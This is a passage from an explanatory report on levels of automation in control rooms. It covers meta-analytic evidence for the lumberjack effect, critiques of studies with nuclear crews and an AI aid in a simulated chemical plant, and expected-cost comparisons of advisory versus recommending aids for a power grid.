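where C is the number of pairs in the same order, D is the number in the opposite order, P is the number of pairs that differ in automation and Q is the number that differ in the outcome.

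The oxygen control results from the last block of Manzey and colleagues' experiment illustrate the calculation. Three aids make three pairs, and all three differ in automation, so P is 3. The diagnosis and recommendation aids tied on the outcome, and the execution aid had a worse result than either. Two pairs therefore differ in outcome, so Q is 2. In both, the more automated aid had the worse result, so D is 2 and C is 0. Tau is then –2 / √6, or about –.82. The team's table lists –.816 for this experiment.

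Tau measures how consistently an outcome rises or falls as automation increases, but not by how much. An aid that delays takeover by three seconds can have the same tau as one that delays it by three minutes.

The team averaged the values across experiments:

| Outcome | Experiments | Average tau | With more automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine performance | 16 | +.51 | Better |
| Failure performance | 9 | –.34 | Worse |
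| Situation awareness | 11 | –.29 | Worse |
| Subjective workload | 12 | –.24 | Lower |

The first two rows show that more automation improves performance while the aid is running, but people do worse when it stops. Researchers call this the lumberjack effect, after the idea that a taller tree has farther to fall.

The evidence is stronger for some of the four rows than for others. With more automation, routine performance improved in 12 of 16 experiments and got worse in only one, while failure performance got worse in five of nine. The average effect on situation awareness barely meets the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = .049 in the team's table), and awareness improved with more automation in two of the 11 experiments.

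The evidence is weakest for workload. The table gives p = .056, just short of significance, but the test statistic it reports, –1.284, corresponds to a p of about .11 for 12 experiments. Subjective workload fell with more automation in six experiments, showed no relation in four and rose sharply in two. Automation can add work as well as remove it when someone has to set up, watch and correct the aid.

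The definition of failure also affects how to read these figures. The team classified performance as failure performance only when an aid had broken down completely and people had to work by hand. It treated errors caused by wrong advice as signs of poor situation awareness and combined them with direct tests of what people knew. The –.34 therefore covers complete breakdowns but not wrong advice.

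### The evidence for the boundary

The team also separately analyzed the six experiments that compared aids on both sides of the action-selection boundary, where an aid starts to recommend or choose actions. The average tau was +.68 for routine performance and –.90 for failure performance. Since the lowest possible value is –1, failure performance appears to drop steeply at this boundary. The team concluded that people become much more vulnerable to failures there.

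But only two of the six experiments have a value for failure performance in the team's table. Those values, –.816 and –1, average about –.91, so the –.90 is almost certainly based on those two alone.

In the first, Manzey and colleagues' life-support experiment, students with the recommendation aid took over as well as those with the diagnosis aid, even though the boundary lies between these two aids. Students took over less well only with the execution aid, the next step. Because the diagnosis and recommendation aids tied, the experiment's tau is –.816 instead of –1.

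The other experiment used the same simulation to study tired operators. Thirty-two engineering students each worked one session by day and one early in the morning after more than 20 hours awake. Half had the diagnosis aid and half had the execution aid. Two aids give only one pair to compare, so tau can only be –1, 0 or +1. Neither aid recommended actions without carrying them out, so the experiment cannot show whether the loss begins with the recommendation or with the execution.

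Neither experiment found that people take over less well after using an aid that only recommends. The same three researchers ran both, and two of them also belonged to the meta-analysis team, so the –.90 has no support from a second laboratory or a different task. That figure is reasonable evidence that aids which carry out actions can weaken people's ability to take over, but poor evidence that the weakening starts at the action-selection boundary.

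The better evidence for the boundary comes from the two experiments on pilots' icing encounters and command decisions, in which the aids gave wrong advice. Both are among the six, but neither contributes to the –.90, because their aids did not stop working.

The team also proposed a mechanism based on the generation effect, the finding in memory research that people remember things better if they have produced them themselves than if they have only read them. Choosing an action may aid memory in the same way. A grid operator who has compared three switching actions may still remember which lines have spare capacity when the aid stops ten minutes later.

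This explanation is plausible and resembles Endsley and Kiris's account of passive processing, but it does not fit the life-support experiment well. Students with the recommendation aid did not have to work out the actions themselves, yet they later controlled the system as well as students who did. Carrying out the listed steps by hand may have taught them enough, or their long training may have made up for the difference. An experiment could separate these explanations by testing what people know about the situation immediately after they choose or receive an action.

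### Whether medium levels are best

Endsley and Kiris's results encouraged the view that a medium level of automation is best, because the machine does some of the work while the operator stays involved enough to take over. A flight experiment in *Task Partitioning Effects in Semi-Automated Human-Machine System Performance* (2014) offers some support. Pilots tracked, monitored and attacked targets, and only the attack task was ever automated. With full automation, the computer found and identified the target and released the weapon. With partial automation, it stopped after identifying the target and left the release to the pilot. Pilots responded faster on the monitoring task with partial than with full automation, although they did the monitoring by hand in both cases. But these responses were measured while the automation was running, so they do not show which pilots would have coped better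 with a failure.

The meta-analysis team disagreed with the general rule. They argued that each increase in automation seems to add some risk when people have to return to manual work, so no level of automation is clearly best or brings benefits without added risk.

The team's method cannot establish this either. If failure performance falls a little at each step across three aids, and every difference is significant, tau is –1. If performance stays level between the first two aids and drops sharply with the third, tau is about –.82. An average of –.34 over nine experiments is compatible with both patterns, and the team acknowledged that the shape of the trade-off cannot be determined from ranks. If performance stays level at first, a company can move from form A to form B, or even to form C, at little risk, whereas with a steady decline every move lowers failure performance.

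In the life-support experiment, the recommendation aid was the medium level of the three. It didn't weaken manual control, which supports the case for medium levels, but it brought hardly any benefit over the diagnosis aid, with 28.5 seconds to the correct repair order against 28.3. Only the execution aid made the students clearly faster, and it also weakened their manual control.

An experiment from 2002 even found an advantage for a high level of automation. As Manzey and colleagues describe it, one group used an aid that recommended actions, and another used an aid that carried them out unless the operator vetoed them. The second group did better when it returned to manual work, apparently because its members had spent more time checking the aid's diagnoses. The veto period gave them a fixed time to check, and practice also affected the results, so the experiment doesn't show that the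 higher level itself caused the advantage.

"Medium" is also hard to apply outside a single experiment, because the middle one of three aids in one laboratory may be the most automated one in another. The two camps' practical advice is closer than their slogans. The meta-analysis team also recommends that people keep some part in choosing and carrying out actions where a return to manual work is a serious concern. A company can apply that advice without deciding which level counts as medium. If its operators may have to reroute power by hand, they should regularly choose and carry out some switching themselves.

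### Students and short sessions

The participants were students in 14 of the 18 experiments, Air Force personnel new to the task in one, and experts in three. The team found no sign that expertise changed the trade-off, but three experiments are too few to rule out an effect. Experts know their system far better than a student can after a day of training, which may help them notice that a diagnosis makes no sense, but they may also have more skill to lose.

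The experiments were also much shorter than real operations. In the life-support experiment, the aid gave 18 correct diagnoses during two hours of work before the first wrong one. A grid operator might see only correct forecasts for two years. Complacency could therefore grow well beyond what a laboratory session can produce, and the loss of skill that worried Bainbridge happens over months without practice. On the other hand, operators in real control rooms have colleagues, procedures and alarms that most participants did not have. Nobody in these 18 experiments had trained with deliberately planted failures, and such training may reduce complacency.

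The trade-off may therefore be larger or smaller in a real control room than in these experiments. Simulator studies of licensed nuclear crews also give reason to doubt that it applies to experienced teams at all.

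## Results with licensed crews and with AI-based aids

Licensed nuclear operators train on full-scope simulators, which reproduce the whole control room and the plant's behaviour. Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) used one in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* to test whether the lumberjack effect applies to experienced crews. The crews carried out test procedures on the plant's pressure relief system. In one condition they worked manually, and in three others a computerised procedure system supported them with increasing degrees of automation. A valve failed to close during the procedures, and the researchers measured how well the crews dealt with it.

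According to the lumberjack effect, crews with more automation should have less to do, know less about the state of the plant and cope worse with a failure. Jamieson and Skraaning found no effect on workload or failure performance, and situation awareness rose with automation. The rise was large. In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* (2018), they had reported a partial eta-squared of 0.30 for what appears to be the same experiment. This means that the degree of automation accounted for about 30% of the variation in awareness scores that other factors in the analysis did not explain. They concluded that the lumberjack model "has little to offer designers of complex human–machine systems".

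### The reply from the meta-analysis team

The journal *Human Factors* published the study online in 2019 and in print in June 2020, together with a reply by Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues titled *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (DOA stands for degree of automation). Three of the reply's four authors had worked on the meta-analysis of 18 experiments. They welcomed a study with professionals and conceded that their own analysis contained few, but raised five objections.

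The most serious problem is that the failure was in the plant rather than in the aid. The lumberjack effect concerns people whose aid stops working or gives wrong advice. A stuck valve is a fault in the pressure relief system, and a working procedure system might well help a crew deal with it. On the grid, the equivalent would be a transformer that fails while form C gives good recommendations, which is a very different test from form C recommending the wrong breaker.

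This objection is largely right, although its strength depends on what the procedure system displayed when the valve stuck. If the system moved on to the next step without showing that the valve was open, the crew had to catch a problem the aid had missed, which comes close to testing for errors of omission. But according to Wickens and colleagues, no crew had to carry on without the system, and none received a wrong instruction from it. The study therefore doesn't show how licensed operators would cope in either situation.

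Wickens and colleagues also pointed out that the study did not measure routine performance, as Jamieson and Skraaning acknowledged. This matters less for the failure results, because the manual condition provides a baseline for them. But without a measure of routine performance, nobody can tell whether the more automated versions brought any benefit to weigh against their risks. In a results table in the 2018 article, Jamieson and Skraaning entered a zero for their experiment under routine performance and left the columns for failure performance empty. If this was the same experiment, they first classified the crews' performance as routine and later as failure performance, which supports the objection that the aid itself never failed.

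The third objection is that the researchers' test of situation awareness measured whether operators knew which plant parameters were important in a given situation, but not whether they knew the current values. A grid operator may know that the load on line 12 is the number to watch without knowing that it has reached 360 megawatts. Wickens and colleagues also suspected that the measure partly tested general knowledge of the plant. That suspicion is weaker, because the same crews worked in several conditions and their general knowledge should hardly have changed from one to the next. Automation may really have left them more time to think about what mattered, but operators also need the current values to take over from a failed aid.

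The study had only eight crews per condition. Comparing each crew with itself made it more sensitive, and it detected the rise in awareness. But the way crews handle a fault may vary much more than their answers to questions, and with eight crews a study can reliably detect only large effects. Wickens and colleagues argued that researchers who claim no effect should report how likely their study was to detect one. Without that figure, the result on failure performance is inconclusive.

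Finally, the operators' own ratings of out-of-the-loop problems did follow the trend that the trade-off predicts, and the trend was statistically reliable. Jamieson and Skraaning discounted these ratings because performance had not changed. The operators may have been reporting a general belief about automation rather than their experience in the simulator. But the study never measured performance during a failure of the aid, so the performance results cannot show that the operators' worry was unfounded.

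The study is still good evidence that more automation doesn't always reduce every kind of awareness. But it didn't test licensed crews under the conditions in which the lumberjack effect is supposed to appear, so it is only weak evidence that they are safe from it.

### Earlier experiments with professionals

Jamieson and Skraaning's second argument does not depend on their own experiment. They picked out the four experiments in the meta-analysis whose participants were not students. The values below are Kendall's tau, as in the meta-analysis.

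| Participants | Routine performance | Failure performance | Situation awareness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military personnel new to the task | –.82 | Not measured | 0 |
| Active-duty military personnel with a futuristic task | 0 | Not measured | 0 |
| Air traffic controllers | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Airline pilots in icing conditions | +1 | Not measured | Not measured |

The four values for routine performance average about +.05, compared with +.51 for all 16 experiments that measured it. This gives some reason to doubt that professionals gain as much from more automation as students do, but the +.05 average is unreliable because it comes from only four experiments with very different results.

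The table contains much less evidence about failures. Only the experiment with air traffic controllers has a value for failure performance. That value is zero because the researchers found no statistically significant difference, which doesn't prove that the conditions were equal. The entry for the pilots covers only accurate displays, so it leaves out the harm that inaccurate ones did. That harm shows that professionals in a realistic simulator were vulnerable to wrong advice, much as the laboratory experiments would predict.

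Wickens and colleagues accused their critics of attaching caveats to studies that supported the lumberjack effect but not to those that contradicted it. The accusation has some merit for the experiment with military personnel, which counts against the effect, because the participants were new to the task and no more expert at it than students would have been.

### Whether levels help designers at all

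This disagreement stems from an older one about what a scale of automation levels is for. David Kaber, Endsley's co-author on the 1999 experiment, reviewed the research on levels in 2018. He acknowledged that the results of individual experiments conflict, but he wanted to keep the scales and make them more detailed so that they would predict performance better. According to Jamieson and Skraaning, he considered levels handy and the best thing human-factors researchers could offer designers until someone found a replacement.

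Jamieson and Skraaning answered that a convenient model that predicts poorly is of little use in safety-critical design. More detail would require far more data, because each additional level needs its own measurements of human performance for each kind of system. They cited a 1985 warning that such data did not exist and probably never would. In their view, complex systems differ in kind from simple ones, so adding variables to a laboratory task will not make it equivalent to work in a control room.

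They supported this with two cases from industry. Several airlines had written policies that ranked cockpit automation in levels. But pilots can switch the autopilot, the automatic throttle and other functions on and off separately, in combinations that don't fit a single ranking. After some experience with the policies, the airlines dropped the levels and let pilots choose whichever combination suited the situation. The second case is from oil drilling, where a technical group had discussed levels of automation at five or six meetings. When the speaker at a 2014 workshop asked whether anyone present had found the concept useful, nobody said yes.

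The car industry did adopt a scale of automation levels, but Jamieson and Skraaning noted that it leaves out automatic emergency braking and lane-keeping assistance, although both intervene in the driving. They also listed design questions that the levels don't settle, such as whether a crew should deal with many separate automatic systems or with one that coordinates the rest, and whether one operator should communicate with the automation or the whole crew should hear the exchange.

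These objections are strongest against a single scale of automation levels. A table that records each task and each type of automation separately can describe the airlines' combinations, much as the airlines ended up doing. Jamieson and Skraaning anticipated this answer and warned that with enough separate scales, researchers would be describing unique cases instead of making general predictions. That is a real loss for a scientist who wants a general law, but less of a loss for a grid company, which needs an accurate description of its own aid. The description shows which parts of the work its operators no longer do, but the company has to test whether they do worse as a result.

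### An AI aid in a simulated chemical plant

The experiments so far used rule-based aids or simulated ones that the researchers controlled. Mietkiewicz, Abbas and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Control Room Operator Decision Making*, built an AI aid for a simulated plant that makes formaldehyde from methanol and air. The simulator has 80 alarms and, as in many real plants, some are irrelevant to any actual problem.

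*Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (Abbas, Amazu and colleagues, 2024) explains in detail the two methods that the aid combines. One is a dynamic influence diagram, a network of probabilities based on expert knowledge and the physics of the plant. It tracks readings over time and identifies a developing fault, sometimes before the first alarm. The aid then displays a shortened procedure with only the steps that apply at that moment.

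If a step calls for an exact setting, such as a flow of nitrogen, the second method supplies it, using a reinforcement-learning program trained to control the plant during that fault. As a safeguard, the aid shows the program's value only if it lies within the range that the influence diagram recommends. Otherwise it shows only the range. The operator acknowledges the suggestion and makes the change by hand. Like form C on the grid, the aid therefore selects actions but does not carry them out.

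Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2024), in *Experiment data*, describe the experiment that tested this aid. It had 92 participants in four groups of 23, and each group had one more form of support than the last:

1. Alarms without priorities, and procedures on paper.
2. Alarms with colours for their priority, and procedures on paper.
3. Prioritised alarms, and procedures on a screen.
4. Prioritised alarms, procedures on a screen, and the AI aid.

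Most participants were master's students in chemical engineering, and a few were university staff. Their average age was 25. After an hour of training, they worked alone through three scenarios of 15 to 18 minutes. In the easiest, the automatic pressure control of a methanol tank failed, and they had to adjust the nitrogen flow themselves. In the second, the nitrogen supply failed, so they had to switch to a slow backup and reduce the pump's power while the backup started. In the hardest, a temperature control failed and set off a flood of alarms. Nobody could repair it from the control room, so the participants had to keep the reactor from overheating until a colleague in the plant fixed the problem.

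At least five papers report on this experiment. *Exploring the Influence of Human System Interfaces* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2024) reports the participants' ratings of the support, and two other papers cover observed errors and recorded performance, all from the same 92 people. Abbas and colleagues compared 47 participants with and without the AI aid, apparently groups 3 and 4, although the group sizes they give, 23 and 25, add up to 48. The paper by Mietkiewicz and colleagues uses the same simulator and scenarios. The agreement between these papers is therefore not independent confirmation, and counting each as a separate experiment would greatly overestimate the evidence.

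### Performance in easy and hard scenarios

Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2025), in *Managing the unexpected*, analysed the performance of 87 participants. In the first two scenarios, the group with the AI aid reacted faster, recovered the plant faster and set off fewer alarms than the group that had only digital procedures. In the second scenario, the AI-aided group's control settings were also more accurate. These differences are unlikely to be due to chance. The AI-aided group's error rate was not detectably lower, partly because almost everyone succeeded in the easiest scenario.

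In the hardest scenario most of these advantages disappeared. The only significant difference between the two groups was that participants with the AI aid acknowledged more alarms. Amazu and colleagues estimated the probability of success in this scenario with two statistical models, a Bayesian network and a logistic regression:

| | Unprioritised alarms, paper | Prioritised alarms, paper | Prioritised alarms, digital procedures | Prioritised alarms, digital procedures, AI |
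|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian network | 22% | 52% | 36% | 31% |
| Logistic regression | 31% | 38% | 43% | 45% |

The researchers emphasised the first row, in which prioritised alarms with paper procedures did better than either more advanced system, but the evidence for this result is weak. They suggested that paper may help in very complex situations because it is familiar and simple.

In groups of about 21 people, the gap between 52% and 36% is three or four participants, and the gap between 36% and 31% is one. When the researchers compared the groups' error rates directly, neither switching from paper to digital procedures (p = .555) nor adding AI (p = .176) made a significant difference. A gap of one participant would give a much higher p-value than .176, so the network's estimates can't simply be the raw success rates.

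The second row reverses the order of the three groups with prioritised alarms. The regression behind it appears to treat the four groups as equally spaced points on one scale, with a single coefficient. Such a model can hardly show that the second group did best, because each step has to change the odds of success in the same direction. Neither row settles whether AI support helped or harmed people in the hardest scenario.

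Prioritising the alarms has better support. It reduced the error rate in the hardest scenario compared with unprioritised alarms (p = .034), and the effect has the same direction in both models. This result still needs some caution, because the paper's three comparisons between groups contain 96 tests, of which about five would be significant by chance alone.

In the network, knowing how many alarms a participant had faced reduced the uncertainty about errors by 0.26 on the researchers' scale. Knowing the scenario reduced it by 0.20, and knowing the type of support reduced it by only 0.01. The type of support had more weight in the regression than in the network, but in both models it mattered less than the difficulty of the situation.

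Part of the trouble in the hardest scenario may be that people had difficulty carrying out the advice. In simulations where the reinforcement-learning program controlled the reactor directly, it kept raising and lowering the cooling, often abruptly. A program can do that easily, but a person who is also dealing with many alarms may not keep up. If so, the recommendations were good but unsuitable for a person to carry out. Nobody tested this explanation, and an aid that made the changes itself would bring the risks of form D.

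*Lessons Learnt From Human-In-Loop Experimental Scenarios For Advanced Automation In Process Safety* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2024) reports that several participants did not immediately notice the AI's suggestions, and some skipped crucial steps. Many preferred the digital procedures, and some turned to the AI only when they had too little time to work through a procedure. Those who tried to follow both at once sometimes thought that the two contradicted each other, became confused and stopped using the AI.

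A supervisor told participants in the hardest scenario to concentrate on the reactor alarm, but none of them focused only on it. One participant pressed the emergency shutdown button while trying to close a display, because both buttons were blue. A label such as "form C" would not have warned the designers about that button, or about two sets of instructions competing on one screen. This supports Jamieson and Skraaning's complaint that levels leave out much of what a designer must decide.

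### Awareness with the AI aid

Abbas and colleagues found that participants with the AI aid reported a lower workload but also scored lower on two measures of situation awareness, a self-rating questionnaire and a set of questions about the situation during the scenario. In the abstract, they claim that the aid increased awareness, which contradicts their results section. Mietkiewicz and colleagues also report less work but somewhat lower awareness, which they attribute to people becoming too dependent on the aid's guidance.

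One of the two measures is hard to interpret because the timing of the questions differed between groups. According to Amazu and colleagues, the researchers questioned most participants at set times, mainly after 6, 8 and 12 minutes, but questioned the AI group right after specific actions. Someone who has just opened a valve is in a different position from someone interrupted at an arbitrary moment. The self-ratings don't have this problem, although people who are out of the loop may not realise how much they have missed.

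Eye tracking showed that during critical alarms, participants with the AI aid looked more at its suggestions than at the procedures. This fits Endsley and Kiris's account of passive processing. Yet within the AI group, participants who followed the suggestions more closely scored higher on the questions about the situation. The opposite would be more likely if relying on the aid always reduced awareness. Perhaps the most capable participants both understood the plant better and carried out the suggestions more accurately.

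Mancuso and colleagues (2025) concluded from the recent literature that lower levels of automation support awareness but demand more mental effort. One of their sources is the paper by Abbas and colleagues, so their summary partly restates the result of that experiment. The experiment is also a poor test of one level of automation against another, because it compared no aid with an AI aid that detected faults early, shortened the procedures and suggested settings all at once. Any of these functions could account for a difference between the groups.

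All three scenarios were also faults in the plant. Abbas and colleagues treated the AI's suggestions as the ideal response and measured how far participants departed from them. Like the nuclear study, the experiment therefore does not show how people cope when the aid gives wrong advice or shuts down. Its results concern routine performance, even in the scenario where most participants failed.

### From the laboratory to the control room

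A grid company can assume with some confidence that its own staff are prone to the kinds of error found in this research, because both students in the laboratory and professional pilots in a flight simulator followed wrong advice. The company should expect some of its operators to follow a wrong recommendation from form C even when the right readings are on the screen.

Effect sizes are much harder to transfer, because the meta-analysis used ranks and most of the participants were students. If a supplier claimed that form C would slow a takeover by 10% compared with form B, this literature could not support the figure.

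The nuclear study does not justify ignoring the laboratory results either. Finding no loss of performance while the aid is working does not show that operators will manage without it. Wrongly expecting no loss is also the more serious mistake, because the company may discover it during a blackout, whereas preparing for a loss that never comes only wastes some money on training and tests.

In the AI experiment, the aid made people faster at routine faults, where most of them would have succeeded anyway, but its advantage largely vanished when many alarms sounded at once and no quick repair was possible. A trial in ordinary conditions could therefore lead the company to overestimate how much the aid will help its operators in a storm.

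Experiments with experienced staff can avoid some of these problems. *A Methodology for Evaluating Operator Usage of Machine Learning Recommendations* describes one at the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in the United States, which has a realistic replica of a grid control room with 16 operator consoles and a wall of 40 monitors. The researchers looked for participants with substantial expertise in contingency analysis, which means working out what would happen if a line or a generator failed. Because of pandemic restrictions, they studied how individuals, rather than a full team, used the machine-learning recommendations. Such an experiment draws on professional knowledge that students lack, but it leaves out colleagues who might ask why the recommended breaker is the right one.

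## Choosing the first level and the highest level

For a grid company, the better choice between form B and form C depends on how often the aid is wrong and how serious the mistakes are that it prevents and causes. A recommendation may prevent more errors than a forecast when the aid is right, but two of the experiments with wrong advice suggest that it also does more harm when the aid is wrong.

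### The expected-cost method

Sheridan and Parasuraman (2000), in *Human versus automation in responding to failures*, proposed a simple way to compare people and machines when deciding which should watch for a fault. Either can detect a real fault, miss one, raise a false alarm, or correctly stay quiet when there is no fault. *Human–AI Collaboration in Automated X-Ray Screening* uses the same four outcomes, which come from signal detection theory, a standard framework for evaluating people, machines and combinations of the two.

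If correct decisions cost nothing, the expected cost of giving the job to either one is

expected cost = f × m × M + (1 – f) × a × A

where f is the probability that a fault is present, m is the probability of missing it, and a is the probability of a false alarm when there is no fault. M is the cost of a miss and A the cost of a false alarm. The company works this out once for the person and once for the machine, and picks the lower figure. Only m and a differ between the two. If faults are rare, f is tiny, so frequent false alarms can make up most of the cost even when each one is cheap.

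Sheridan and Parasuraman pointed out that the method can also compare different modes of automation. For two aids that leave the final choice to an operator, a convenient version is

expected cost = N × [(1 – p) × r + k × p × w]

Here N is the number of decisions a year and p is the share of them in which the aid is wrong. The operators' error rate is r when the aid is right and w when it is wrong. The factor k is how many times as serious an error is when the aid is wrong as when it is right. If k is 1, the result is the number of errors.

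### Forms B and C compared

All the numbers in this example are invented. The grid has 1,000 overloads a year, and operators without an aid choose the wrong remedy in 2% of them, or 20 errors a year. With form B, they err in 1.2% of cases when its forecast is right and in 10% when the forecast is wrong. With form C, the error rates are 0.4% and 60%.

| Aid wrong in | Errors with form B | Errors with form C |
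|---|---|---|
| 1% of cases | 11.9 + 1.0 = 12.9 | 4.0 + 6.0 = 10.0 |
| 2% of cases | 11.8 + 2.0 = 13.8 | 3.9 + 12.0 = 15.9 |

In each cell, the first number is the count of errors made while the aid was right, and the second is the count made while it was wrong. Form C is better when the aid is wrong 1% of the time and worse when it is wrong 2% of the time, although a supplier could describe the aid as "98% accurate or better" in both cases.

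To find the point where the two forms break even, the company compares what form C gains with what it loses. When the aid is right, form C lowers the error rate by 0.8 percentage points compared with form B. When the aid is wrong, it raises the error rate by 50 points. The two effects cancel out when

(1 – p) × 0.8 = p × 50

which gives p = 0.8 / 50.8, or 1.57%. Form C has to be right about 62 times to make up for being wrong once.

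Errors caused by wrong advice may well do more harm than ordinary ones, because an aid is more likely to fail when the network is in an unusual state, and an operator who trusts the advice may take longer to notice the damage. If such errors do five times as much harm, the loss of 50 points counts as 250, and the break-even point falls to 0.8 / 250.8, or 0.32%. An aid that is wrong 1% of the time would then do as much harm as 16.9 ordinary errors in form B and 34.0 in form C.

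The result depends just as much on how operators respond to wrong advice. In the life-support experiment, operators made errors at similar rates when the diagnosis and recommendation aids were wrong, about 43% and 50%. With those figures and equal costs, form C would remain the better choice until the aid was wrong about 10% of the time. The company therefore can't choose based on the supplier's accuracy figure alone. It also needs to know how often its own operators follow a wrong recommendation, which it can't learn from the software itself.

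### What the calculation leaves out

The table assumes that both forms are wrong equally often. But form C has to choose a remedy as well as make a forecast, so it can fail in one more way. If form B's forecasts are wrong 1% of the time, form C leads to fewer errors only if its recommendations are wrong less than about 1.5% of the time. That leaves a margin of only half a percentage point for all the mistakes it could make about maintenance work, breaker faults and neighbouring lines.

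A yearly average also hides when the failures happen. Suppose that 50 of the 1,000 overloads occur in storms, and that 8 of the aid's 10 wrong answers fall among those 50:

| | Errors with form B | Errors with form C |
|---|---|---|
| 950 ordinary overloads, aid wrong in 2 | 11.6 | 5.0 |
| 50 storm overloads, aid wrong in 8 | 1.3 | 5.0 |
| Whole year | 12.9 | 10.0 |

Form C is still better over the year, but in storms it produces almost four times as many errors as form B. In theory, the company would do best with form C in ordinary weather and form B in storms, which would give 6.3 errors. The actual gain would probably be smaller, because the operators would lose their recommendations when they were busiest, after months in which they had rarely chosen a remedy themselves.

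Automation can fail in unusual conditions. *A Review of Human-Automation Interaction Failures and Lessons Learned* (Sheridan and Nadler, 2006) describes an ATR-72 airliner that flew into icing near Chicago in 1994. The crew could see ice on the wings but did not know that the autopilot was correcting for a tendency to turn right. When the autopilot reached the limit of what it could correct, it disengaged, as its designers had intended. The aircraft rolled sharply to the right, and the surprised crew could not regain control. They could have learned little about how the autopilot would behave at that moment from the number of hours it had flown correctly.

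The error rates can change as operators lose practice. If the 60% for form C rose to 90% over several years, form C would give 13.0 errors at an aid error rate of 1%, slightly more than form B. The US National Research Council's *The Future of Air Traffic Control* (1998) recommended designing systems so that recovery from a failure does not depend on skills that are likely to fade. The example also omits hours when the aid is not running, when faded skills would matter most.

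The example also omits false alarms, because it counts only real overloads. If form B forecasts another 300 overloads that would never have happened, operators may reroute power unnecessarily, and each switching action carries some risk. Sheridan and Parasuraman's original criterion includes false alarms, so the company can add a term for them once it knows how often they occur.

Finally, the choice of level depends on what the company wants to minimise. Inagaki's *Adaptive Automation* (2003) describes a computer simulation that compared levels 5, 6 and 7 of Sheridan and Verplank's scale in an emergency procedure for a ruptured steam-generator tube in a nuclear plant. Level 6, which has a veto period, gave the shortest expected completion time, while level 7, which has none, was best for the operator's workload. A company that counts only wrong remedies would overlook both completion time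 and workload.

### Time, reversibility, checking and accountability

Even if the company has good numbers for all of this, other important questions remain, including whether the operator has enough time. The National Research Council's 1998 panel wrote that the important safety consequences of a failure depend on how far the available time exceeds the time people need to recover. It also warned that using a typical response time can lead to a very different conclusion from using the longest one. If a line will disconnect in ten minutes and a typical operator needs four minutes to find a remedy without the aid, that operator has six minutes to spare, but if the slowest operator on the roster needs twelve, that operator will find the remedy two minutes too late.

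The company should also consider whether it can undo the action. Opening a breaker to redirect power may be easy to reverse a minute later, as long as no other line has become overloaded. If the company disconnects a district, however, closing the breaker again doesn't undo what happened in a hospital whose emergency generator failed to start. An average cost per error hides this difference unless the company calculates the cost separately for reversible and irreversible actions. It has good reason to require a person's decision for irreversible actions even where the calculation slightly favours the machine, because the underlying estimates may be wrong.

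Having an operator make the decision adds little protection if the operator can't check the advice independently. If Form C recommends a breaker because of a faulty sensor, an operator who checks the recommendation against the same sensor won't find the error. A useful check needs another source, such as a second measurement or a telephone call to the substation, and enough time to consult it.

A second source of advice can make matters worse if it contradicts the first and the operator has only seconds to find out which is right. Airliners carry a collision-avoidance system that can instruct pilots to climb or descend, and pilots are supposed to start the manoeuvre within five seconds. The system occasionally gives unnecessary instructions, so pilots may disregard one if they are certain it is wrong. Sheridan and Nadler's review includes the 2002 midair collision over Überlingen in Germany,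 in which a pilot followed advice from air traffic control instead of the system's instruction.

Someone also has to be responsible for the result, and it should be someone who could have changed it. The National Research Council's *Flight to the Future* (1997) gives the example of the Airbus A320, whose pilots must turn off certain flight control computers to override the protection that keeps the aircraft within its flight limits. Some other airliners have softer limits that the crew can override. If form D had similar authority over a breaker, it would be unreasonable to hold the operator on duty responsible for the switching.

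With form C, the operator keeps formal authority but may not feel responsible for the decision. *Towards a Theory on Process Automation Effects* (Vu, Haase and colleagues, 2025), a review of 52 papers from the journal *Human Factors*, reports that people tend to blame automation for failures and overlook their own responsibility, more so at higher degrees of automation. Meanwhile, according to the paper on X-ray screening, fewer operators bear more responsibility for harder final decisions as automation grows.

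The company should decide in advance how it will treat an operator who accepts a wrong recommendation and one who rejects a correct one, because if it investigates only rejections, operators will learn to accept recommendations by default.

### Whether to start with information only

A cautious company might start every aid as form A or B and consider recommendations later. The best argument for this rule is that a new aid's error rate is uncertain. In the invented example, form B causes fewer errors than having no aid as long as less than about 9% of its forecasts are wrong, but for form C the limit is about 2.7%. If the supplier promises an error rate of 1% and the true rate is 5%, form B gives 16.4 errors a year and form C gives 33.8, compared with 20 without an aid. A company that wants to limit the damage from a bad estimate would choose form B even though form C is better at the promised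 rate. Sheridan and Parasuraman likewise discussed criteria other than expected value.

Operators who start with form B also keep choosing remedies themselves, so they stay in practice. The company learns where the forecasts are unreliable before it bases recommendations on them. *Flight to the Future* emphasises that designers cannot foresee every situation in a complex environment. An operator's experience may therefore be needed exactly when the aid's model no longer fits.

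Yet information only is a poor first level for tasks in which people can't act in time. A protective relay detects a short circuit on the grid and triggers a circuit breaker to disconnect the damaged part. ENTSO-E, the association of European transmission system operators, gives 150 milliseconds as an example of a standard time for clearing a fault, which is too short for anyone to read a message and respond. According to GE Vernova's *The Philosophy of Protective Relaying*, a relay's main function is to limit the effects of short circuits, and its secondary function is to show people what has failed and where. The relay acts first and informs people afterwards, so a company that started with information only would leave out the relay's main function.

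For a short circuit, an advisory aid is far worse than full automation and no better than having no aid. When operators have about a minute to act, it can be worse than both. Suppose a line will disconnect in 60 seconds. An experienced operator without an aid recognises the situation and opens the usual breaker after 45 seconds. With form C, the same operator spends 10 seconds reading the recommendation and 55 seconds checking it, and is too late. Form D would have opened the breaker in two seconds. The operator could save time by accepting the recommendation unchecked, but then the company has all the risks of form D with a slower response.

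Inagaki analysed a similar problem mathematically. When an engine fails during take-off, the pilot has only one or two seconds to recognise the alert, understand the situation, decide whether to stop and, if so, begin to slow the aircraft. The pilot should stop if the aircraft is below a certain speed, V1, and continue if it is above it. Inagaki's model allowed for false alerts, pilots who misread the situation or hesitate, and losses that depend on the circumstances. Inagaki then used the model to compare the expected losses once an alert had sounded.

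The pilot should decide at speeds far below V1. The computer should decide at speeds very close to V1 if the pilot might hesitate because it is unclear whether the engine has really failed. Between these speeds, the better choice depends on the situation.

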